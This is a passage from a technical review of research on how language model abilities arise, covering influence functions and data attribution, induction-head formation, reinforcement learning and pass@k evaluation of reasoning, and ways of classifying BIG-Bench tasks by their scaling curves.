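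The results for reasoning are much weaker. Antoniades and colleagues conclude that generalization drives improvement on GSM8K, but the Pythia and OLMo base models they tested solved only about 3% of its problems, so there was little improvement to explain. Du's group also found that Pythia models do no better than chance on MMLU. A low correlation could also mean that matching phrases is a poor way to find the text that helps with mathematics, since a page on solving equations may share no phrases with a word problem about apples.

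### How an influence function works

Influence functions need no guess about what useful text looks like. The ideal measurement would remove one training text, retrain the model and compare the two models' probabilities for a particular answer. With millions of texts, that would require millions of training runs. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

influence of text z on answer a = ∇L(a)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

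Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training text, which lists how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. ∇L(a) is the same list for the answer. If the two lists are similar, parameter changes that help the model predict the text also make the answer more probable, and the score is positive. H is the Hessian, which records how the gradients change as the parameters move. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how far the text would shift the parameters.

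A model with one parameter, θ, shows how accurate the estimate can be. Suppose it is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 9, with a loss of ½(θ − x)² on each number x. Training settles on the average, θ = 4. The influence function estimates that removing the 9 would lower θ by (9 − 4)/3, to 2.33, whereas retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The estimated change is in the right direction but too small, because the 9 was a third of the data. With a thousand numbers, the estimated change from removing one would be off by only 0.1%.

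A language model's Hessian, H, is far too large to compute, with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Some methods leave out H and compare the gradients directly. Antoniades and colleagues did this for 50 documents per test question, and found that documents containing both an input phrase and its paired output phrase had more influence than documents containing only the output phrase. Other methods approximate H, usually one layer at a time.

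### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare how models answer factual questions with how they reason. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they scored a sample of 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each, or 2.5 billion tokens in total. Scoring every pretraining document for a single question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining itself.

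Each model received 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 that required step-by-step mathematics. In the mathematical tasks, both models had to find the slope of a line. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved linear equations. Each model could already solve its tasks at least 80% of the time.

For factual questions, the researchers found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, they found it there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. A lack of answers in the sample does not fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions they found documents that contained a step of the calculation but ranked outside the top 500.

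The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to show how to do the calculation. Text or code explaining how to find a slope ranked among the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with another that used different numbers, while most factual questions depended on different documents. To check whether this was only because the mathematical questions looked alike, the researchers compared them with questions that had similar wording but needed no reasoning. Those questions mostly lacked the pattern, though the formatting of the steps accounted for some of it.

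Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the mathematical rankings about ten times as often as chance would predict, and other sources of code about twice as often. Code was also overrepresented among the documents with the most harmful influence. But Zhao and colleagues found that removing standalone programs from pretraining did not generally hurt mathematics. Both results can be right, because their models without standalone programs still saw text that mixed code with explanations. A program that helps with one answer may also be unnecessary if other text teaches the same procedure.

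Ruis's group acknowledges the opposite possibility, that the models might depend on a few rare documents for mathematics, which the sample missed. If the models had trained on a trillion tokens, for example, the sample would cover 0.25% of the text, and a document that occurred 100 times would be missing from it 78% of the time. The group considers dependence on rare documents unlikely because the highest-ranked documents were so relevant and simple subtraction and multiplication hardly require rare sources. This argument is reasonable for the tasks they chose but would be weaker for a more specialized skill.

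The scores also hold attention fixed and measure changes only in the other layers, although the sudden gains in the Pythia models came largely from attention heads. Because the models had finished training, the rankings show which texts support the finished models' answers, and these may differ from the texts that made the ability appear.

### Which texts build an induction head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied how an ability forms by replacing the answer in the influence formula with a measure of how well one attention head works. For an induction head, they measured how strongly it promoted the correct next token in repeated random sequences. They computed the influence only on that head's parameters, using training text from when the head formed. For the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, they scored all 1,024,000 sequences (about 2 billion tokens) from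 a 1,000-step window, rather than a sample.

They then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential sequences, roughly 10% of those in the window, delayed the formation of the induction head, and adding extra copies of them sped it up. Removing or duplicating randomly chosen sequences had little effect. In a stricter comparison, they added other sequences with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, and these had a smaller effect than the influential sequences.

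Many of these sequences looked like rubbish, including XML markup, LaTeX source, database records and one text that repeated "Aczg" over and over. This agrees with the finding of Aoyama's group that induction heads require reliable repetition. A language model extracted general patterns from 2,000 influential sequences and wrote programs that generated more text of the same kind. Adding this artificial text raised the induction score by 10% to 16% in all four models. The largest model gained 10% from patterns in the smallest model's influential texts, compared with 3% from patterns in its own. This supports the claim in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) that the texts that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

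In Chen, Luo and Pan's experiments, the influential sequences affected how soon the head formed, but much of the remaining text could produce it too. Models trained without these sequences eventually reached similar induction scores, and the score kept rising even when the researchers randomly removed 95% of the sequences in the window. The influential sequences were also spread evenly over training, with no cluster just before the jump. Chen, Luo and Pan describe them as necessary for the head to develop, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

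In-context learning, measured by how much a long context reduces the loss, improved and worsened along with the induction head. This is stronger evidence for a link than the coincidence in timing that Olsson's group first observed. It still doesn't isolate the head's effect, because repetitive text could also train other components that use context. Removing parallel phrases could likewise affect more than one mechanism.

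The researchers also computed influence scores for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but retraining those models to test the results was too expensive, so they could only inspect the highest-ranked texts. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became stronger when others weakened, which suggests that tracing a single head will become less informative as models grow.

### Comparing predictions with raw counts

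Some predictions come from the combined statistics of many texts, so looking for individual sources would be pointless. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared Pythia's predictions with simple counts from the Pile. For any context, the empirical probability of a token is

p(token | context) = (times the token follows the context) / (times the context occurs)

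A model with unlimited capacity that minimized its training loss exactly would reproduce these probabilities, in effect memorizing the corpus. Izzo measured how far the real models deviated from them by adding up the absolute differences in probability for every token and halving the total. The resulting distance ranges from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for no overlap. If one word follows a context 60% of the time and another 40%, and the model gives each 50%, the distance is 0.1.

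He tested about 84,000 strings from the corpus, chosen to cover a wide range of lengths and frequencies. For 20% of them, the distance was under 0.006. Many of the best matches were fixed templates, such as a piece of XML that occurs 6.4 million times and always continues the same way. The 20% applies only to this selection, so it does not mean that models have memorized a fifth of ordinary text. In a random selection, almost every string would be long and occur only once.

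Large distances between the model's predictions and the corpus counts often reflected sensible generalization. The phrase "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurred once in the corpus, so the counts gave a probability of 100% to the one word that followed it. The model spread its probability over many words, as a person would. Other mismatches look more like failures. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the largest model deviated more from the counts when the real continuations were more varied, with a correlation of 0.81. After one common line of code, the continuations in the corpus were as varied as a choice among about 300 equally likely tokens, while the model's prediction was as varied as a choice among about 1,000.

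Chance in training explains only part of the gap between the models and the raw counts. Izzo compared models that differed in their random seed and the order of their training text. The larger models resembled each other more than they resembled the counts, so they seem to have learned to depart from the counts in similar ways.

This method can identify predictions that simple counting would also produce. It reveals little about the abilities that people find most surprising, because the formula is undefined for a context that never occurs in the corpus, such as a new sum. It also covers only one token at a time, whereas a solution to a word problem may be a hundred tokens long. A close match doesn't prove that the model stored the counts. After "2 + 2 =", a model that adds and a model that remembers the answer would give nearly the same prediction.

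### How reliable are influence scores?

Researchers have only recently begun to check influence scores for pretraining against cases where the source is known. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose a property, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself" or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and trained a second model without the sentences that contained it. If only the first model got the property right, it must have learned it from those sentences, and a good influence score should rank them highly.

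On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the property. How often they did depended on the property, the model's size and the Hessian approximation. Earlier studies had found that plain keyword search was better than influence scores at finding documents that state a given fact. The scores may still be right, because a sentence can help a model learn a fact without stating it, for example by showing how people write about capitals.

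*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested whether sentences that do not contain a grammatical pattern help a model learn it, using 15 patterns. Removing the most influential of these sentences lowered accuracy on the pattern more than removing the same number at random. The retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though the models learned from no more than about 100 million words or tokens. The amount of computing needed explains why few researchers make this check.

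Influence estimates are also likely to contain errors, because the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and developers usually stop training language models earlier. Retraining with a different seed can change an answer more than removing one text does, so the effect of a single text is hard to measure even by retraining without it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data.

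Accurate scores for individual texts can still mislead about their combined effect. Suppose two textbooks teach the same procedure and either is enough for a model to learn it. Removing only one has no effect, so both get a score near zero, but removing both would eliminate the ability. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), one common test of attribution methods is whether they predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. Random subsets will rarely leave out every text that teaches a common skill.

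Retraining has a related problem when the removed set is too narrow. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase of the form "a beautiful five days" from the training text. The model still learned to accept such phrases from related constructions. Someone who had searched the original corpus would have found many of these phrases and could easily have concluded that they were the source of the ability.

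Access to training text limits all of these methods. Briakou's and Ruis's groups studied text that belongs to Google and Cohere, so outsiders can't repeat their searches. Pythia's text is open, but its models are too weak to show many of these abilities. The Command R models that answered Ruis's questions had also been further trained on instructions, and the researchers did not trace the influence of that text.

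A more basic difficulty is that some abilities may not come from any particular text. Sindlinger's test works only for properties found in specific sentences. The researchers call this an idealization, because a model may also acquire a property by combining what it learned from many texts. If a model adds numbers by combining skills from price lists, program code and school exercises, no single set of documents about addition accounts for the ability.

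## Does later training create abilities or bring out existing ones?

In 2022, ChatGPT could follow instructions and decline questions beyond its knowledge, which GPT-3 had done poorly or not at all in 2020. Later training may have taught the model these abilities or made abilities from pretraining easier to bring out.

### What outsiders could infer about GPT-3.5

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) tried to trace each ability of GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, to a stage of training.

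| Stage | Abilities that they traced to it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Writing text, knowledge of the world, in-context learning |
| Training on code | Writing programs and, probably, step-by-step reasoning |
| Instruction tuning | Following instructions, including kinds not seen in training |
| Reinforcement learning from human ratings | Detailed and balanced answers, conversation, refusing questions beyond the model's knowledge |

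Fu and colleagues argued that the last two stages of training "unlock" abilities rather than "inject" them, mainly because those stages used so little data. OpenAI had reported using only about 77,000 instruction examples, and instruction tuning took 0.4% of the computation used to pretrain Google's PaLM. Fu and colleagues called the unlocking claim a hypothesis so strong that it was hard not to believe. But a small amount of data is only indirect evidence, because a model that already knows a lot might learn something new from a few examples.

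More direct evidence was hard to get because the models were closed. Outsiders could compare the versions that OpenAI offered, but these differed in several ways at once. Fu and colleagues had to guess that OpenAI had built GPT-3.5 on a newer model than the original GPT-3, because its training text ran to 2021 and it accepted longer prompts. They also had to correct one of their main observations, that an early instruction-tuned model couldn't reason step by step, after learning that it could, though much less well. For ChatGPT, they relied on users' impressions because OpenAI didn't yet let outsiders run standard tests on it.

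Later training also seemed to weaken some abilities. One instruction-tuned version did better than its predecessor when the prompt contained no examples, but worse when it did. If a chatbot fails a task, its base model may still be able to do it.

### Forecasting an ability by fine-tuning weaker models

Researchers can train an open model on a task and see what changes. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this with many checkpoints of each of the OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical).

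With a few examples in the prompt, accuracy rose above chance only below a certain pretraining loss, as Du's group had found on MMLU and GSM8K. Fine-tuning on the task produced a curve of the same shape, but the rise began at a higher loss, in weaker models. More fine-tuning examples moved it further. Snell and colleagues described each curve as

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score before the rise, A is the steepness of the rise and E is the loss at which it starts. They then modelled how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

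E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

To make a forecast, they fine-tuned only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which were still at or close to chance when prompted. They fitted the constants to the results and reduced D to the few examples that fit in a prompt. The formula then gave the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning. They tested this forecast on the two larger models.

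On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. The researchers left out the stronger checkpoints to measure how early they could have made the forecast. On MMLU, the first models to show the ability had used 4.3 times as much computation as the models needed for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

They also made a forecast that they couldn't check. On APPS, a hard programming test, the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of problems. They estimated that a model trained in the same way would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, plausibly between 250 and 500 billion. The losses at 70 and 325 billion parameters differed by only about 0.15, so an error of 0.1 in the predicted loss, which still counts as a success, could mean a model two or three times as large.

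The forecasts work, but Snell and colleagues don't know why. Fine-tuning may speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused anyway, or it may reveal an ability the model already has. Fine-tuning can't teach these tasks to every model, since the weakest checkpoints still scored near the bottom after training on the task. Pretraining must have supplied something that the fine-tuning examples could not, though not necessarily the whole ability.

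### Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start with

Fine-tuning shows a model the right answers. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find them itself. For maths and programming, developers usually let it attempt a problem several times and have a program check each answer, with a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method, GRPO, then compares the attempts:

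advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts is right, its advantage is 2.6 and that of each wrong attempt is −0.4. If all eight are wrong, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, the chance is less than 0.1%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require a new way of reasoning therefore give the model no successful attempts to learn from. Reinforcement learning is good at making rare successes common, but it can help with a problem the model never solves only if what the model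 learns from other problems carries over.

### Giving the base model hundreds of attempts

To see whether a base model could already solve a problem, researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts will solve it at least once in 50 attempts about 92% of the time. An ordinary test allows only one attempt, which would usually fail.

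In practice nobody knows p, so researchers collect n attempts, count the number of correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one correct answer among ten attempts, pass@5 is 50%.

OpenAI introduced this estimate to test models that write programs. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to maths, programming and questions about images, comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version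 at k = 128.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at several points. These are its scores on two sets of maths problems, in per cent:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
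| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training more than doubled the model's single-attempt score on both tests, but didn't help it solve more of the problems within 256 attempts. The drop in score at 256 attempts is less certain than the lack of improvement, because three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared matched or slightly beat the base model on Omni-MATH with that many attempts.

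The trained model mostly solved problems that the base model could also solve. Of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024, a Qwen base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of the same 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those.

By contrast, a Qwen model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model at every k. So later training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, and the limit that Yue and colleagues observed applies to reinforcement learning as developers practised it in early 2025.

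### Learning to combine skills

It is hard to tell from maths or programming whether later training creates abilities, because base models have already seen a great deal of both. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used artificial operations on strings of letters instead. The model first learned each operation separately, then trained with reinforcement learning on problems that required two operations in a row. For example, if one operation reverses a string and another writes it twice, the model would have to turn "ab" into "ba" and then "baba".

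After this training, the model could handle new pairs of operations and longer chains than it had practised. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. Reinforcement learning on single operations did not have them either, since it made the model better at each operation but not at combining them. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies saw no new skills because they used tasks where the base model already succeeded often enough within k attempts.

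Other experiments support this. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a transformer learned to simplify strings of symbols step by step, so the researchers knew exactly what it had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning led it to merge several steps into one and to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Training the model on its own correct answers helped only at first. *Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar benefit in ordinary maths. Models that practised on pairs of problems, where the second required the answer to the first, did better on chains of three.

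In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used another artificial task and reached a different conclusion. They taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to calculate in a number system with unfamiliar symbols. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One version learned to work forwards, another learned to work backwards, and a third was trained on both methods but used them at random.

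All three versions solved about 80% of short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only model leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The third model reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited which problem. None of the models invented a method it had not been shown. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a large gain just by teaching a model to choose well among methods it already has. But this experiment involved only two methods, so it provides little evidence about combinations that take many steps to discover.

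Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that models learned to combine operations in short programs during fine-tuning, but only when the examples had no shortcut that gave the answer without combining the operations. A handful of such examples was enough, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result on longer chains, possibly because the tasks differed. The large effect of a few examples also weakens the argument that instruction data is too small to create abilities.

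Longer chains of operations are a slightly ambiguous test. Park, Kaur and Arora point out in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that researchers often confuse combining skills in new ways with handling longer problems. A model might fail a chain of four operations because it makes an error tracking its position in the chain, even though it can combine the operations.

### Agents that search for information

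A model that uses tools can gather information during an attempt, so it may be able to do things that repeated guessing can't. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must look up the director's name and then search for it. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that required two searches and gave each version 64 attempts at 100 test questions of each kind.

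| Type of question | Before training | After fine-tuning on expert examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths without tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do on the last type. But the agent solved only five new questions of that type and lost one it had solved before. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly 22% of the time. On the maths questions, which were not part of the training, it gained three and lost three. The comparison with fine-tuning gives stronger evidence. On the last type, the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved, even though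 both had trained on the same 200 problems.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search agent. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the original model's best in sixteen. The practical improvement is big, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model lacked the ability, because a model that succeeds 2% of the time would still fail all sixteen in 72% of cases.

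### How the stages of training depend on each other

These disagreements are hard to settle with ordinary models, because nobody knows everything in their pretraining text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore trained small models (100 million parameters) entirely on artificial maths word problems in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Each problem required a known number of arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which largely excluded lucky guesses.

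The models were pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained with reinforcement learning on problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. The base model could already solve some of these training problems in 128 attempts. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the training problems were all familiar or far too hard.

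Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about the tasks they studied. Training can barely raise pass@k when the base model already solves nearly every problem within k attempts, and a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Between these extremes, success on slightly harder problems can prepare a model for problems it previously could not solve.

Pretraining also had to teach the basic skills in roughly the right setting. In another experiment, the models saw problems of every length about one subject, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems about a second subject, such as teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning then used both subjects equally. The models learned to solve longer problems about the second subject, even ones with 20 operations, when it made up 1% of pretraining, but not when it made up 0.1% or less. In a pretraining run of 10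 billion tokens, 1% is still about 100 million tokens.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model still predicts the next token, but on a narrower selection of text that resembles the later tasks. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations in both stages. Allocating 20% to reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy on new problems of that difficulty. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, allocating 80% worked better, and a combination of the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

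This suggests that mid-training gives a model enough initial success for reinforcement learning to build on. The effect of one stage therefore depends on the others, and an ability can come from several stages together. The experiment separates the effects of the stages much better than a comparison of commercial models does, but its models are tiny and were trained only on one kind of puzzle.

### Ability or luck?

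A rare success is good evidence of an ability only if it would be very unlikely by chance. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts at each problem, and that many random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. A program that passes a full set of tests is much harder to produce by accident. Base models also caught up on programming, so guessing can't explain the whole result.

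To check the maths results, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and it solved 24 of them with valid reasoning at least once. For AIME, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the model could sometimes guess the answer without writing out any reasoning. The base model solved seven of the remaining 18 less than 5% of the time. They could judge six of these, and five had at least one valid solution. Most of these rare successes were therefore not pure luck, though the numbers are small.

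Even valid reasoning leaves the question of how often a model must succeed. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability as everything it could solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, that would include nearly everything, because a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small. If a correct solution has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, it would write that exact solution about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Any usable test needs a limit, and the limit affects the verdict:

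| Success rate per attempt | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% | 10% |

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats a problem as out of reach if the base model has at most a 40% chance of solving it in 256 attempts, which is a success rate of at most about one in 500 per attempt. The paper says its cut-offs are not fundamental constants, and a study with 1,024 attempts would put many of the same problems within reach.

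*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes another metric, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ across all values of τ, with most of the weight on low values. At k = 256, more than 99% of the weight falls on success rates below 2%. A high pass@256 therefore shows that a model solves many problems at least occasionally. Cover@0.5 or Cover@0.9 is more useful to someone who needs reliable answers.

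The choice of limit can even make the same improvement look like two different things. Suppose a base model gets each step of a problem right 20% of the time, independently, and reinforcement learning raises this to 90%:

| Steps | Before: one attempt | Before: 1,024 attempts | After: one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16% | 81% | 66% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 0.3% | 43% |

In both problems, training has only made the model more reliable at the same steps, even though it seems to bring out an ability the base model already had on the four-step problem and to create a new one on the eight-step problem. This greater reliability could partly explain the gains that Zhang and colleagues found on longer problems.

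The experiment by Yuan and colleagues is harder to explain this way. The model learned to combine operations when it practiced on pairs, while practice on single operations only made it more reliable at each one. In terms of the product rule, reinforcement learning raised c, the probability of combining the parts correctly. The separate operations came from earlier training, but at least in this artificial task, the ability to chain them seems to have come from reinforcement learning.

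## Can tasks be sorted by how performance grows with scale?

Studies of emergent abilities usually start with tasks on which scores jumped as models grew. To find out how common such tasks are and whether they share anything, researchers need a rule for sorting tasks by their scaling curves. The rules they have tried often put the same task in different groups.

### Measuring a jump

BIG-Bench, the source of many reported jumps, came with two scores for the shape of a curve. Put the models in order of size and call the change in performance from one model to the next a step. In the form that *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* uses,

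linearity = range / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = range / √(median of the squared steps)

The range is the best score minus the worst, and is negative if the worst score came from the larger of the two models. One very large step raises the mean of the squared steps a lot but hardly affects the median. A curve that stays flat and then jumps therefore has low linearity and high breakthroughness.

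Schaeffer and colleagues used the second formula, which they call the emergence score, to search BIG-Bench for jumps. They found possible cases under at most 5 of its 39 metrics. For example, suppose four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median step is 10. The range is 85 points, so the emergence score is 85 / 10 = 8.5. If the models had climbed from 5% to 90% in equal steps, the emergence score would be 3.

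The formula doesn't say how high a score must be to count as a jump. A cut-off of 100 would reject this example, despite the leap from 20% to 90%, because a curve with a range of 85 points would need a median step below 0.85. GPT-3's results on adding three-digit numbers and restoring words with cycled letters show how much the score also depends on which models are in the plot:

| Curve | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
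|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 20 and 90% | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| 5% to 90% in three equal steps | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3, addition, all eight sizes | 2.9 | 267 |
| GPT-3, addition, four largest sizes | 1.9 | 10.6 |
| GPT-3, cycled letters, all eight sizes | 6.1 | 7.1 |

Leaving out the four smallest models lowers the addition score from 267 to about 11, although accuracy still jumps from 8% to 80%. Most of the high score came from a series of small models that all failed. Their median step was 0.3 percentage points, or six of the 2,000 test problems. A median step of two problems would have raised the score to about 800. The cycled letters task, on which GPT-3 improved gradually, scores nearly as high as the invented curve with a 70-point jump. A single cut-off therefore can't work for plots with different numbers of models.

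Schaeffer's group treated a high score only as a hint of emergence, and so also used Wei's hand-marked list.

### Sorting 210 tasks by eye

Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by eye, calling a task emergent if performance stayed near chance and then clearly rose with scale. They thought any numerical definition of "near chance" would just encode somebody's judgement, so two of them looked at the curves together and had to agree on every task they labelled emergent.

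| Group | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly improving | 58 | Simple arithmetic, general knowledge |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | Modified arithmetic, word unscrambling |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | Logic grid puzzles, English proverbs |
| Flat (no model beat chance) | 45 | Multistep arithmetic, sudoku |
| Other | 40 | Spelling bee, moral permissibility |

In the last group, 27 tasks had better-than-chance scores that were unrelated to scale, and larger models did worse on five tasks. The rest had too few examples, incomplete results or some other problem.

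Wei's group then looked for types of task that tend to be emergent, using keywords chosen by the people who submitted the tasks. The keywords with the highest shares of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Logical and causal reasoning did not stand out, and arithmetic had a fairly low share even though it had provided some of the first examples of emergence. The group concluded that there were no clear trends. Most keywords covered fewer than 20 tasks, so classifying a few tasks differently could have changed the ranking.

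This counts against the popular idea that tasks which mainly require memorized knowledge improve steadily while tasks with several steps jump. Flat curves were easier to interpret. Eight of the 13 visual reasoning tasks were flat, which is unsurprising because the models had to read pictures as text.

Closely related tasks often ended up in different categories. Simple arithmetic improved smoothly, modified arithmetic was emergent and multistep arithmetic was flat. A fourth task, called "arithmetic", began to improve sharply at only a billion parameters, and Wei's group put it under "other". A test of social bias appears in two formats, and performance improved smoothly with scale in one but got worse in the other. Performance on cycled letters was flat in BIG-Bench, though GPT-3 had improved steadily on OpenAI's own version.

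How performance grew with scale also depended on the model family. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, performance jumped to more than 20% above chance with the largest Gopher model. But the BIG-Bench version of the test is among the tasks on which performance had no relation to scale.

The groups also depend on when the tasks are sorted. Before PaLM, the 42 tasks in the third row would have been flat, bringing the flat total to 87 instead of 45. Wei and colleagues regarded the remaining flat tasks as candidates for future emergence, so "flat" meant only that no model had succeeded yet.

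Some evidence suggests that the groups differ in more than the shape of their curves. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared 12 BIG-Bench tasks with steady growth and 6 with breakthroughs, plotting accuracy against perplexity on held-out text. On the breakthrough tasks, accuracy rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8. At the same point, the 30- and 175-billion-parameter models began to separate right options from wrong ones. The researchers had picked the six tasks because their curves jumped, so the jump itself is expected. The gap between right and wrong options is more informative because it doesn't depend on an all-or-nothing score. A perplexity of 8 is a loss of about 2.1, close to the threshold of 2.2 that Du's group found on MMLU, but the models and test texts were different, so this could be a coincidence.

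### Growth faster than a scaling law

All of these rules depend only on the part of the curve that an ordinary test can detect. PassUntil, the method of repeated attempts, also measures much lower success rates. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* uses these rates to define emergence more strictly, as performance that grows faster than a scaling law for the task predicts.

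The law follows from the one for loss. Assume that the loss on every token of a correct answer falls towards zero as the same power of model size N. The probability of producing the whole answer is then about

P = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where c reflects how hard the task is and α how quickly models improve. Taking logarithms gives −ln P = c × N^(−α), so each tenfold increase in size divides −ln P by the same number. If a task follows the law, a plot of log(−ln P) against log N is a straight line. If the line bends downwards, −ln P is shrinking faster and faster, which the paper calls accelerated emergence. If it bends the other way, progress is slowing down.

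Here are three imaginary tasks that start out the same:

| Relative size | Slower than the law | Follows the law | Faster than the law |
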